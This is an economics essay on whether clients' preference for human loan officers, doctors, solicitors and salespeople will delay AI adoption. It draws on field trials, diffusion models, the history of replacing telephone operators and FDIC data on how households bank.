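# Client Relationships as a Brake on AI Adoption: Evidence from Banking, Medicine, Law and Sales, and What It Means for Forecasts

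## What clients get from a human provider, and why it might slow automation

Clients' preference for human providers is one of several forces that may slow the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) in service industries. It matters most in banking, medicine, law and sales, where a client may deal with the same loan officer, family doctor, solicitor or account manager for years. AI can now do much of what these people do, but some forecasters think it will change the economy later than its abilities alone would suggest, because clients will keep asking for a person. Whether the forecasters are right depends on how many clients would refuse a capable AI, and for how long.

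In online selling, an AI agent has already matched human staff among visitors willing to talk to it. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial that included 20 commercial websites with staffed live chat. Some visitors got the site's own sales staff and others got Javo, an AI sales agent made by Tannenbaum's company. Among visitors who wrote at least one message, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead, against 11.20% of those who talked to a person. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. The chat window identified Javo as an AI, so visitors who disliked the idea could ignore it, and the comparison leaves them out.

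Surveys suggest that many clients are not willing to give up a human provider. *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) describes a study of more than 2,100 US investors by the consultancy KPMG and SIFMA, the trade association of American securities firms. It found that trust in AI-only advice had fallen and that demand for human guidance had grown in every generation. SIFMA's members employ human advisers, so it has an interest in this result. Adoption also depends on what people choose when the choice has real consequences for them (revealed preference), and the survey records only what they say they would choose (stated preference).

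### Four things a relationship provides

Clients who ask for a person may want different things. Some need a provider who knows their circumstances, some want a person they can hold accountable, and some need persuading or encouraging. Others value human contact for its own sake.

Private information is easiest to see in lending. Suppose a baker applies for a loan after a bad quarter. The accounts show falling sales, but the loan officer, who has visited the shop for six years, knows that roadworks closed the street and that the baker always phones before missing a payment. Economists call lending based on this kind of knowledge "relationship lending". Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, call the knowledge "soft" because it is difficult to reduce to a number or separate from the person who gathered it, and its meaning depends on context. A record of past payments is "hard" because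 it means the same to anyone who reads it.

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured the value of soft information by studying what happened to borrowers when their loan officer was away. They used records from BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. During an absence, the chance of getting a new loan, normally about 6%, fell by a fifth, and borrowers in good standing became more likely to miss payments. When an officer fell seriously ill and could brief nobody, clients got fewer loans, and some borrowed from other banks instead, which suggests that they were sound borrowers. But when an officer resigned, with a few weeks' notice and a reputation to protect, clients lost no access to credit.

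A loan officer can hand over much of what they know about a client, given time and a reason to do it. If a few weeks of briefing can pass this knowledge to a colleague, software with the officer's notes and correspondence could probably absorb a good deal of it too. Liberti and Petersen describe a precedent from the nineteenth century, when American credit agencies gathered facts and rumours from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and condensed them into two scores. The scores lost detail, but they let merchants sell on credit to strangers in distant towns. Current AI models work directly with text and speech, so they need to discard less.

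A machine cannot learn what clients decline to tell it. Drexler and Schoar found that borrowers applied for fewer loans while their officer was away, so part of the effect of an absence came from the clients' own behavior. But Vereckey (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that clients prefer an AI adviser to a human one when the details are embarrassing. A bank relationship also provides more than knowledge of the borrower. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, a working paper on Italian banks, found that AI credit scoring reduced the extra cost that firms bear in normal times when one bank knows them better than its rivals do. During the Covid crisis, AI scoring gave firms no additional protection on credit or interest rates.

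A human provider also gives clients someone to hold accountable. Suppose a solicitor handling a house purchase overlooks a neighbour's right of way across the garden. The buyer can complain to the regulator and claim on the solicitor's insurance, and the solicitor may lose the right to practise. Better software would overlook fewer rights of way, but greater accuracy would not make it accountable in this way. The company that runs the software could accept liability instead, as a carmaker does for faulty brakes, but that would take contracts, insurers and perhaps new law as well as better engineering. Meanwhile, a hybrid service, in which a person deals with the client while software does much of the work, keeps a named person accountable.

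Human providers motivate their clients, as when a physiotherapist asks every Thursday whether the patient has done the exercises. A machine can also do this well. *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2025) reports on a Johns Hopkins trial in which an AI app and human-led coaching reduced the risk of diabetes to a similar degree among adults with prediabetes. According to the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, 64% of the app's users completed the programme, against 50% of those with a human coach. Slightly more of the human-coached group lost at least 5% of their weight (20% against 17%), but the researchers did not formally test this difference. Convenience may explain much of the app's higher completion rate, since the app was available at any hour and the human programme began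 with 16 weekly sessions.

Getting people to do something they would rather avoid is harder to automate. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about 42 dollars) with AI callers permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days. A month after the due date, it had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue sum on debts just below that line than on those just above it. The gap was still about 5 points after a year. In a randomised experiment, borrowers who answered a first call from an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who answered one from a person, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. One possible reason is that people feel no moral duty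 to a machine.

The AI callers in that study were not very good, so the result may not apply to other jobs that depend on a sense of obligation. Upgrades between August and October 2021 alone raised what the AI recovered in the first five days by 3 points. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* found that AI collectors beat human ones by 49% to 94% when they showed the right emotion for the case, which meant friendliness towards borrowers who were slightly late and displeasure towards repeat offenders. With the wrong emotion, they did worse than people. Persuasion therefore looks more like a skill that machines can learn than one that only people can have.

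Human contact is hard to automate when clients value it for itself. A widower who could pay his bills by phone goes to the bank on Fridays because he likes talking to the cashier. Better machines can't supply this, because part of what he wants is contact with a human. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls such goods and services the relational sector.

Making software warmer may not win over clients who prefer a human provider, because software already does well on warmth. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a psychology background averaged 3.71 for empathy, while replies by three AI models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Telling people who wrote each reply does not reliably reverse the result. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to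 AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice higher than human-written advice even when they were told which was which.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine painful events, such as arriving to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then to pick a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". Participants picked the human deck significantly more often, but when they picked the AI deck they rated its replies higher. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants whom the participants would never meet wrote the human replies, so loyalty to a particular person cannot explain the choice. The participants showed a human premium, which is what a client would give up, in price or quality, to have a person rather than a machine provide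 the service. They gave up some quality, by their own ratings, but they did not have to pay or wait, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much more they would have given up.

### Other causes of delay

People often keep doing jobs that clients would happily hand to a machine. Four other causes of delay look like client preference from outside, and mistaking them for it leads to bad forecasts.

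The most obvious obstacle to automation is licensing and liability law. Many countries let only licensed people prescribe medicines or represent clients in court. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that where rules require a licensed human to bear professional responsibility, the demand for that human comes from law rather than economics. A legislature could remove such a rule in a year, regardless of what clients want.

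Payment rules can also steer clients towards human providers, though less visibly. If a health insurer covers a doctor's visit but not an AI consultation, a patient may choose the doctor only to save money.

Weak technology is the cause that most easily distorts older evidence, as the debt collectors show. The cleanest way to rule it out is to keep the machine the same and change only what clients know about it. Luo and colleagues did this in 2019 with phone calls offering loan renewals, an experiment that both Tannenbaum and Choi and colleagues discuss. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as well as proficient workers, but disclosing it at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. The drop does not measure preference alone, because customers also judged the disclosed bot less knowledgeable. That was a reasonable guess about a chatbot in 2019, and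 better experience of AI could change it.

Finally, firms reorganise slowly. A bank may need to join up old record systems, retrain staff and rewrite its procedures before it can offer an AI adviser, and until then its clients can't choose one. Only data on clients who were actually offered an AI adviser can separate the effect of slow reorganisation from that of client preference.

### Lags, ceilings and takeoff

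The share of clients using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few clients switch early. Each new user then makes the next easier to win, because friends report that the technology works, prices fall and firms build their service around it. Adoption rises steeply until most of the willing have switched, then levels off as the rest switch slowly or not at all.

Clients' preference for people can slow adoption or limit how far it goes. It can lengthen the adoption lag, the years between a technology being able to do a job and doing that job for most clients. It can also raise the adoption ceiling, defined here as the share of clients who never switch, however good or cheap the machine becomes. If that share is above one half, the lag never ends, because the technology never does the job for most clients.

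Early on, slow adoption is very hard to tell apart from adoption that will stop short of some clients. A technology that has won 15% of clients after five years might eventually reach everyone or might be near its limit. The shape of the curve gives a clue. On a symmetrical S-curve, adoption grows fastest at half its final level, so if the yearly gains begin to shrink at 15%, adoption is heading for about 30%, and about 70% of clients will not switch. Real curves are less regular, and one bad year can look like the start of a lasting slowdown. An apparent ceiling may also rise as younger clients replace older ones, although the survey that Randall describes offers little support for this, since it found demand for human guidance rising in every generation.

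Forecasters need to know whether clients' preference for human providers will delay automation or permanently limit it. A delay postpones when AI does most of the work but doesn't change the eventual level of output, because growth is slower at first and then faster when late adopters switch. A limit can reduce output permanently, though by less than it first seems if clients who insist on a person accept a hybrid service.

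Forecasters also use "takeoff" for two kinds of sudden acceleration. One is in AI capability, as when AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and the other is in economic growth. Clients who insist on a human banker directly affect economic growth, but they affect the pace of AI research mainly through AI laboratories' revenue.

### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people, and he finds three limits to automation.

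The general equilibrium limit comes from comparative advantage. In Susskind's example, Lionel Messi should play football and leave knitting to others even if he were also the world's fastest knitter. Machines that outperform people at everything would likewise be most useful where their lead is greatest, which leaves some tasks for people, though possibly at wages too low to live on. The preference limit applies where people simply prefer that a human do the task. Chess is thriving decades after a computer beat the world champion, because spectators want to watch people play. The moral limit applies where people believe a human ought to do the task, as many believe about sentencing in a criminal court.

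Some of what clients get from a human provider falls under the preference limit, but less than professionals tend to suppose. Susskind argues that professionals often confuse the way they have always solved a problem with the outcome the client wants. Shoppers accepted automated checkouts and taxpayers accepted online tax software, although both replaced personal contact. Judged by outcome, the baker wants the loan and will take it from anyone who understands the business, and the patient wants to recover. Accountability falls partly under the moral limit and partly under the law. Only the widower at the bank, who wants the conversation itself, is a clear case of preference.

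Susskind doubts that even this limit would hold everywhere. Hardly anyone would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became, and tastes may change, perhaps even towards a liking for machines. On this view, most clients weigh a human process against a better or cheaper result, and may choose the machine if its advantage is large enough. Susskind's argument concerns how far automation could go once machines can do everything, and it leaves open how many years clients would take to accept them.

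## How a preference for people turns into a delay

How long a client takes to accept a capable machine depends mainly on the size of the client's human premium and on how fast the machine gets better or cheaper. A simple model with invented prices and premiums illustrates how the two combine.

### A premium that scales with the price

Suppose a person charges a fixed fee for a service, while the AI's quality-adjusted price falls at a steady rate g each year. Adjusting for quality means an AI that does the job twice as well for the same fee counts as half the price. A client with no preference switches when the two prices are equal. A client with a human premium of m stays until the person costs more than (1+m) times as much as the AI, so someone with m = 1 will pay up to double for a person.

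After the prices become equal, the AI's price must therefore fall by a further factor of (1+m) before this client switches. A price that falls at rate g shrinks by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. Setting e^(gt) equal to 1+m and solving for t gives the extra delay:

extra delay in years = ln(1+m) / g

When m = 1, the delay is ln(2)/g, the time the AI's price takes to halve. A client who would pay double for a person delays switching for 14 years if the price halves every 14 years (g of about 5%), and for one year if it halves every year (g of about 69%, compounded continuously). The delays for some other premiums are as follows.

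| Human premium | Price halves every 14 years | Price halves every 3 years | Price halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (m = 0.25) | 4.5 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 100% (m = 1) | 14 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 300% (m = 3) | 28 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 900% (m = 9) | 47 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

Because of the logarithm, a client who would pay ten times the AI's price waits only about three times as long to switch as one who would pay double. Doubling g, the rate at which the AI's price falls, halves every delay in the table. A forecaster dating the switch therefore gains more from a precise estimate of g than of the premium.

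The person's fee may also change. If wages rise by 2% a year, the gap between the two prices widens faster and the delay gets shorter. A hybrid service lengthens the delay, because the software makes the adviser cheaper too. If the AI's price halves every year while the hybrid service gets cheaper at a rate of 20% a year, the client with m = 1 delays for about 1.4 years instead of one. The hybrid service can't keep getting cheaper at that rate indefinitely, because the client still has to pay for the person's time.

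The formula also assumes that clients pay these prices themselves, but often they don't. If visitors in Tannenbaum's trial of online sales chat had paid what each conversation cost the seller, only someone willing to pay about 55 times the AI's price for a person would have chosen one. But visitors paid nothing for either, so the AI's lower cost gave them no reason to prefer it. Bank customers and insured patients are often in the same position. Cheaper AI will lead them to switch only if the bank or insurer charges extra for a person or stops offering one.

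### A premium fixed in dollars

A percentage premium shrinks to almost nothing as AI becomes nearly free. Once the AI costs one cent, a client with m = 1 will pay no more than two cents for a person. A percentage premium therefore poorly describes the widower who goes to the bank for the conversation, since his enjoyment of it doesn't depend on the AI's price.

His case fits better if human contact is worth a fixed amount, h dollars, to each client. Suppose the person charges $100. A client with h = $40 switches once the AI costs less than $60. That happens about nine months after the prices become equal if the AI's price halves every year, and about ten years after if it halves every 14 years. A client with h = $120 never switches, because the person is still the better deal by $20 even if the AI is free. The delay grows quickly as h approaches the person's fee. A client with h = $99 waits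 until the AI costs $1, which takes more than six halvings.

Which version fits depends on why the client wants a person. Private information and persuasion make the person's work more effective, so a client who wants them is in effect rating the AI's work as lower quality. A percentage premium describes this reasonably well, and it should shrink as the AI learns more or persuades better. If the client wants someone to hold accountable, or human contact for its own sake, the preference is closer to valuing a separate benefit, and that value doesn't fall when the AI gets cheaper.

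The dollar version produces an adoption ceiling and the percentage version does not, but the ceiling can move. If rising wages push the person's fee from $100 to $150, the client with h = $120 will switch once the AI costs less than $30. But people may value human contact more as they get richer, which would raise h too. The ceiling rises over time if the fee grows faster than h, and falls if h grows faster.

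### How differences among clients produce an S-curve

Clients differ in how much they value dealing with a person, so they don't all switch at once. Suppose the person charges $100, the AI's price halves every two years, and clients' values of h follow a bell curve with an average of $60 and a standard deviation of $40. About 7% of clients prefer a machine and have switched by the time the prices are equal. The share that has switched rises to 22% a year later, 40% after two years, 55% after three and 65% after four, and then slowly approaches 84%. The other 16% value a person at more than $100 and never switch.

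In this example, the AI is serving most clients about 2.6 years after the prices become equal. If its price halved every 14 years instead, that would take about 18 years, but the same 16% of clients would still never switch. A faster fall in price brings the date forward without changing the share of clients who eventually switch, while a shift in clients' tastes changes both. If the average value of h were $100 instead of $60, half of all clients would never switch, however cheap the AI became.

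Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, call models in which adoption depends on differences among adopters "rank" or "probit" models. They contrast these with models in which adopters influence one another, such as epidemic models, where people learn from earlier adopters. Both kinds produce S-curves but lead to different forecasts. If AI stopped getting cheaper, adoption would stop in the bell-curve example but continue in an epidemic model as clients heard good reports from their friends. The two processes can also reinforce each other, since early adoption makes later adoption easier (Stokey, 2021).

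Economists often summarise an S-curve with a logistic formula:

share adopting at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here b sets the speed of adoption, a places the curve in time, and K is the share that eventually adopts, so a share of 1 − K never switches. A larger average premium shifts the curve to the right, and a wider spread of premiums flattens it. K falls when more clients value dealing with a person at more than the person's fee.

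The formula describes how many people use a technology better than it describes how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that the spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic curve when measured by intensity of use. This matters for professional services because many clients will use both AI and a professional. A patient who asks an AI about a rash but sees a doctor about a lump counts as an AI user while still relying on the doctor.

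### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention, using data on 166 countries over two centuries. The average was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. The published version (2010) put the average at 45 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in the 2008 estimates, and differences between countries explained 18%.

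Their model resembles the delay formula. The lag is proportional to ln(1+b), where b measures the barriers to adoption, and it is shorter when the technology frontier advances faster. But b covers every kind of barrier, from regulation to the cost of equipment, so their estimates can't be read as human premiums.

Later studies of more technologies found similar averages. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) found a mean lag of 42 years across 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues extended the list to 31 technologies, adding mobile networks and green energy, and found a mean of 41 years.

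| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag in years, Comin and Mestieri | Mean lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | not included | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | not included | 2 |

Lags have shortened over time. Comin and Mestieri found that they fell by about 0.8% in Western countries and about 1.1% elsewhere for each year later that a technology was invented. Extending the Western trend to a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, gives a lag of about 8 years. That is a rough guide, because the trend explains only about a quarter of the variation among Western countries. Fink and colleagues found a much faster decline, of 5.7% a year, for technologies invented after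 1990. But the only such technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network, and they counted the people within reach of a signal, whether or not those people used it.

These lags differ from the adoption lag that matters for a bank's or a doctor's clients. They start at invention, so they often include years when the technology couldn't yet do the job well. They also end when the technology first arrives in a country, as Stokey (2018) notes of Comin and Hobijn's estimates, so they leave out the years it takes to reach most users. The first difference lengthens the measured lag and the second shortens it, and the net effect varies by technology.

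Comin and Mestieri also separate when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it, much like the difference between an adoption lag and an adoption ceiling. Countries outside the West used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western countries on average. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates narrowed while the gap in intensity widened. In their model, differences in arrival dates explain much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the divergence in the twentieth. A forecast of when AI will reach a profession is therefore a weak guide to how much it will add to output.

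Two years after ChatGPT's release, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. But trying a chatbot is easy, and most people who try one keep their doctor and their bank.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Telephone operators are a useful case because they offered personal service and a machine eventually replaced them. In the early American network, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could make the connection instead. AT&T, which dominated the industry for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's network, the Bell System, by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last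 manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

Customers' attachment to their operators is one possible explanation for the delay. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, describes how an operator knew her 50 to 100 assigned customers by name, looked for people around town when they didn't answer, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police in an emergency. Managers at the Bell companies believed that no machine could match this service, and objected that dialling made customers do work that operators had done for them. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, write that operators gave the service a "human touch", that some users were upset at having to dial, and that AT&T had to win users over or make arrangements for those who refused.

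However, much of the delay came before the machine was good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved money nor improved the service. Mechanical switching did not match operators for speed and accuracy until around 1917, and AT&T then began to recommend it for large cities. By 1940, about fifty years after Strowger's invention, most Bell telephones had dial service. The adoption lag was a little over twenty years, counted from when the technology could do the job.

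Feigenbaum and Gross explain the first 30 years, up to 1919, largely by interdependence. AT&T had built its whole business around operators, including its handsets, telephone numbers, directories, billing and emergency service. Callers in large cities identified a number by the name of its exchange followed by four digits. A numeric dial couldn't handle a name, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let callers dial the first three letters of the exchange. It also had to rewire or replace exchange buildings, retrain staff and teach the public to dial.

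Their model shows why a firm in this position may not automate at all for a long time. Replacing one central task with a machine saves money on that task but leaves the machine mismatched with the manual tasks around it. If the mismatch costs more than the machine saves, the firm won't automate that task alone, however cheap the equipment is. It waits until the technology is good enough to justify changing everything together.

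They explain the next 60 years mainly by small markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. The cost of operators therefore rose steeply in large cities, and a machine saved much more there than in a small town. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had switched at least some telephones to dial, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its exchange closed.

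Feigenbaum and Gross do not attribute any of the delay to customers' preferences or examine preference as a rival explanation. They examine whether AT&T automated switching only to support changes elsewhere in the business, but company records show that switching itself was the target. Operators' other duties, such as writing billing tickets, were not the main obstacle, because AT&T passed them to other workers when it automated. Regulation should have sped up automation, because it limited AT&T's profits to a return on its capital and so gave the company a reason to invest in equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross are less sure about the effect of AT&T's monopoly. But Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to convert its network and Australia from 1912 to 1991, both under state-owned telephone services, so the long delay was not peculiar to AT&T.

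We can't tell from the AT&T record how much preference mattered, because customers did not choose between an operator and a dial. AT&T converted whole exchanges at once, usually at midnight on a Saturday. Customers' preferences could slow the change only by influencing managers, who may have misjudged what customers wanted. The timing is also ambiguous. Small towns got dial service late, as we would expect from the economics of small markets, but customers there may also have known their operators best.

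Smaller companies that competed with Bell are better evidence. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market, and some offered automatic service in small towns decades before Bell did. According to Price, they advertised its privacy, lower cost and freedom from operators' mistakes. Some small-town customers were evidently willing to use a machine, but most of the independents' customers still had operators. In 1910 only about 300,000 of 11 million American subscribers had automatic service. If independents still served about half of all subscribers, as they had in 1907, only about one in twenty of their customers could dial. This suggests that cost and quality slowed the spread of automatic service even at firms with no old system to protect.

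Researchers also disagree about why Bell finally automated. Price gives most weight to the sharp rise in wages during and after the First World War, which made operators more expensive. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities with higher employment among young women, a rough measure of how hard operators were to hire, automated sooner. They point instead to AT&T's growth, which required more operators than the company could easily find. In the model, either cause would shorten the delay by raising the cost of the human service.

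Computers spread through offices under similar constraints. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that every dollar firms spent on computing hardware required at least $1.70 more for software, data systems and reorganisation. Spending on reorganisation took off only in the mid-1990s, a decade after personal computers reached office desks, so a client who still dealt with a person in 1990 may have had no alternative.

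### Telling preference apart from other causes

The most direct test is to offer clients a person and a machine at the same price and quality and see which they choose. Varying the price difference then shows how much more they will pay for a person. Suppose a tax adviser offers the same return prepared by a person or by an AI, and charges $20 extra for the person. Clients who choose the person have an h of at least $20. Offering the person for $50 or $100 extra to other randomly chosen clients would show how h varies across clients, and researchers could then use the model to calculate the lag and the ceiling.

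But clients must also believe the two services are equally good. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, customers judged the same sales bot less knowledgeable when they knew it was a bot. Letting clients use both services for a few months before choosing would reduce this problem. The remaining premium would come closer to measuring a preference for people, though it could still partly reflect a wish for someone to hold accountable.

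New firms offer another test, because they have no old systems to replace, no staff to retrain and no existing client relationships. If an AI-only firm quickly takes a large share of the market, incumbents were probably slow because of reorganisation rather than their clients. If it wins a few clients and then stalls, client preference becomes a more likely explanation, provided that the firm's product is good and the law allows it to compete on equal terms. The level at which growth stops is more informative than early growth, because the first clients to join an AI-only firm are those who care least about dealing with a person.

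It also helps to check whether clients could have switched at all. Price describes a study which found that 90.5% of American banks with more than $300 million in deposits offered internet banking in 2003, compared with 10.5% of those with less than $25 million. A survey that year would have found far fewer online customers at small banks, but that would have been weak evidence of what those customers wanted.

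Sudden rule changes can help separate the effect of client preference from that of licensing and payment rules. If a government lifts restrictions on a service and use jumps within months, the rules were holding patients or borrowers back. If use barely changes, the cause could be preference, weak technology or slow firms. The rise in remote medical consultations in 2020 is a well-known example, but the pandemic also made patients afraid of waiting rooms. In such cases, use after the emergency ends is better evidence of preference than use at the peak, as long as the new rules stay in place.

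Differences between age groups can show whether a preference is likely to last. Licensing and slow reorganisation affect clients of every age, so if a firm offers all its clients the same AI and the older ones choose a person more often, the difference probably comes from the clients. But older clients may also have more complicated finances or illnesses, and so a good reason to want a person. Comparing 60-year-olds today with 60-year-olds ten years ago helps separate the effect of age from the effect of growing up with different technology.

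If attitudes change only as new generations replace old ones, a falling price will do little to speed adoption. With adult clients spread evenly across a sixty-year age range, about a sixth are replaced each decade. If every new client accepted a machine and every existing client refused one, machines would take thirty years to serve half the market, whether the price of AI halved every year or every decade.

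## Banking: cash machines, mobile apps, lending and investment advice

Bank customers have had more choice than telephone subscribers did. AT&T converted a whole exchange overnight, but a bank that installed a cash machine usually kept its tellers. Customers' choices between the two are therefore better evidence of how much they valued dealing with a person, at least until banks began closing branches.

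### Cash and deposits

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine at a branch on Long Island in 1969. The number of machines grew to about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by the mid-2010s, according to the blog Conversable Economist, which used figures that the economist James Bessen collected.

Early cash machines swallowed cards and paid out the wrong sums, according to Oks's essay *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). They became reliable enough for wide use only in the mid-1970s. In 1977 Citibank spent $50 million putting them in its branches. A *New York Times* reporter who visited a branch in Queens found that most customers would rather queue for a teller than try the machine.

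Those customers could see both options, and dealing with a person meant waiting a few minutes. The scene is therefore rare evidence of a preference for dealing with a person at the start of an automation. But the preference was slight, and some of it was probably a sensible fear of losing a card.

The reluctance faded because the machines were more convenient. A transaction took about 30 seconds at a machine and several minutes with a teller, and machines worked at night and at weekends. Banks had a reason to install them because each transaction cost 27 cents, compared with $1.07 with a teller, though customers paid neither amount. Cash machines also did not count as branches, so banks could put them where interstate banking rules kept branches out. The number of machines per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000.

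The total number of teller jobs barely changed as cash machines spread, even though the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13. Oks quotes the economist David Autor, who found that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004 while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Banks opened more branches because each one needed fewer tellers and was cheaper to run, and many states were relaxing their limits on new branches at the same time. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

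Anyone who had used teller employment to date the adoption of cash machines would therefore have been wrong by decades, because in 2004 the machines were widespread but the job losses had not yet begun. The same could happen with AI, so a forecast of when a machine will do most of a task should not be used to predict when the people who did it will lose their jobs.

### From the branch to the phone

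Everyday banking has since moved almost entirely out of branches. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, surveys households every two years. FDIC (2024) reports the answers of almost 30,000 households in June 2023, including how those with bank accounts had most often done their banking over the previous year.

| Main way of using the account (% of households) | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
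|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 33.3 | 28.7 | 24.8 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Mobile phone | 5.5 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 34.0 | 43.5 | 48.3 |
| Computer or tablet | 33.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 |

Most of the remaining households relied on cash machines.

Between 2017 and 2019 the phone's share of households rose by 19 points and the computer's fell by 14, so much of the phone's gain came from computers rather than tellers. Their combined share rose more steadily, from 39% of households in 2013 to 52% in 2017 and 68% in 2023. Banks had offered online banking since the 1990s, so it took them roughly twenty years to reach most households.

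Oks argues that the phone destroyed teller jobs, although the cash machine had not, because it removed the reason to visit a branch. The cash machine did only one of the teller's tasks, so customers still went to the branch and needed staff for the others. With an app, a customer can deposit a cheque by photographing it, check a balance and pay a bill without going in. Once few people visited, banks could close branches. Likewise, AT&T would have gained little from automating its switchboards alone.

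The timing broadly supports Oks. There were about as many full-time teller jobs in 2010 as in 2007. The number then fell from 332,000 to 235,000 by 2016 and 164,000 by 2022. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%, mostly in wealthier areas, where residents took up digital banking first.

But the phone is unlikely to explain the first part of that fall. Full-time teller jobs had already dropped by 29% by 2016, when between 9% and 15% of households banked mainly by phone and about 37% mainly by computer. The desktop computer probably caused much of the early decline, though Oks gives it little weight. Branch closures also make it harder to tell what customers wanted. Bank of America shut about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025, and some of the people who stopped using its tellers must have done so because their nearest branch had closed.

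The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook page, *Tellers*, counts 339,200 tellers in 2025, a broader measure than Oks's full-time figures, and projects a 13% fall to 294,500 by 2035. The bureau expects fewer customers at the counter and fewer tellers in each branch, partly because banks are installing video kiosks that let a teller serve more customers from one place. These kiosks are a hybrid service that keeps a person in view at a lower cost.

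#### Who still goes to a teller

Age and income both matter a great deal.

| Households that mainly used a teller (%) | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Householder aged 15 to 24 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| 25 to 34 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 35 to 44 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| 45 to 54 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| 55 to 64 | 24.3 | 15.8 |
| 65 or older | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Income under $15,000 | 35.9 | 27.4 |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 31.7 | 27.8 |
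| $30,000 to $50,000 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 20.3 | 15.7 |
| $75,000 or more | 13.1 | 8.2 |

Richer households use tellers much less than poorer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if customers treated a teller as a small luxury. Some of the gap reflects age, since many retired people have low incomes, and some reflects time, since retired people can more easily spare an hour at the bank than people who would otherwise be at work. Access also matters, since about 12% of American households had no smartphone in 2023. The figure was 17% outside metropolitan areas, where 24% of households relied mainly on tellers. The survey's teller users therefore include some people who like using a teller and some who have no good alternative, and the data cannot separate them.

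Few people avoid machines altogether. Only 3.6% of households with accounts relied solely on tellers in 2023, down from 5.7% in 2019. Among those aged 65 or older, the figure was 9.1%. But 68% of households visited a teller at least once in 2023, slightly more than in 2021, and 74% used three or more banking methods. The typical customer pays bills on a phone and goes to the counter when something unusual comes up.

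Teller use stopped falling between 2021 and 2023, but the longer record suggests the decline has only paused. From 2013 to 2019 the share of households relying mainly on tellers shrank by about 7% a year. At that pace it would have reached 15.4% in 2023, and the actual figure was 15.1%. The pandemic seems to have pushed customers out of branches early, and the share then held steady until it was back in line with the earlier trend. A share of about 13% in 2025 would continue the decline, while one still close to 15% would point to a floor.

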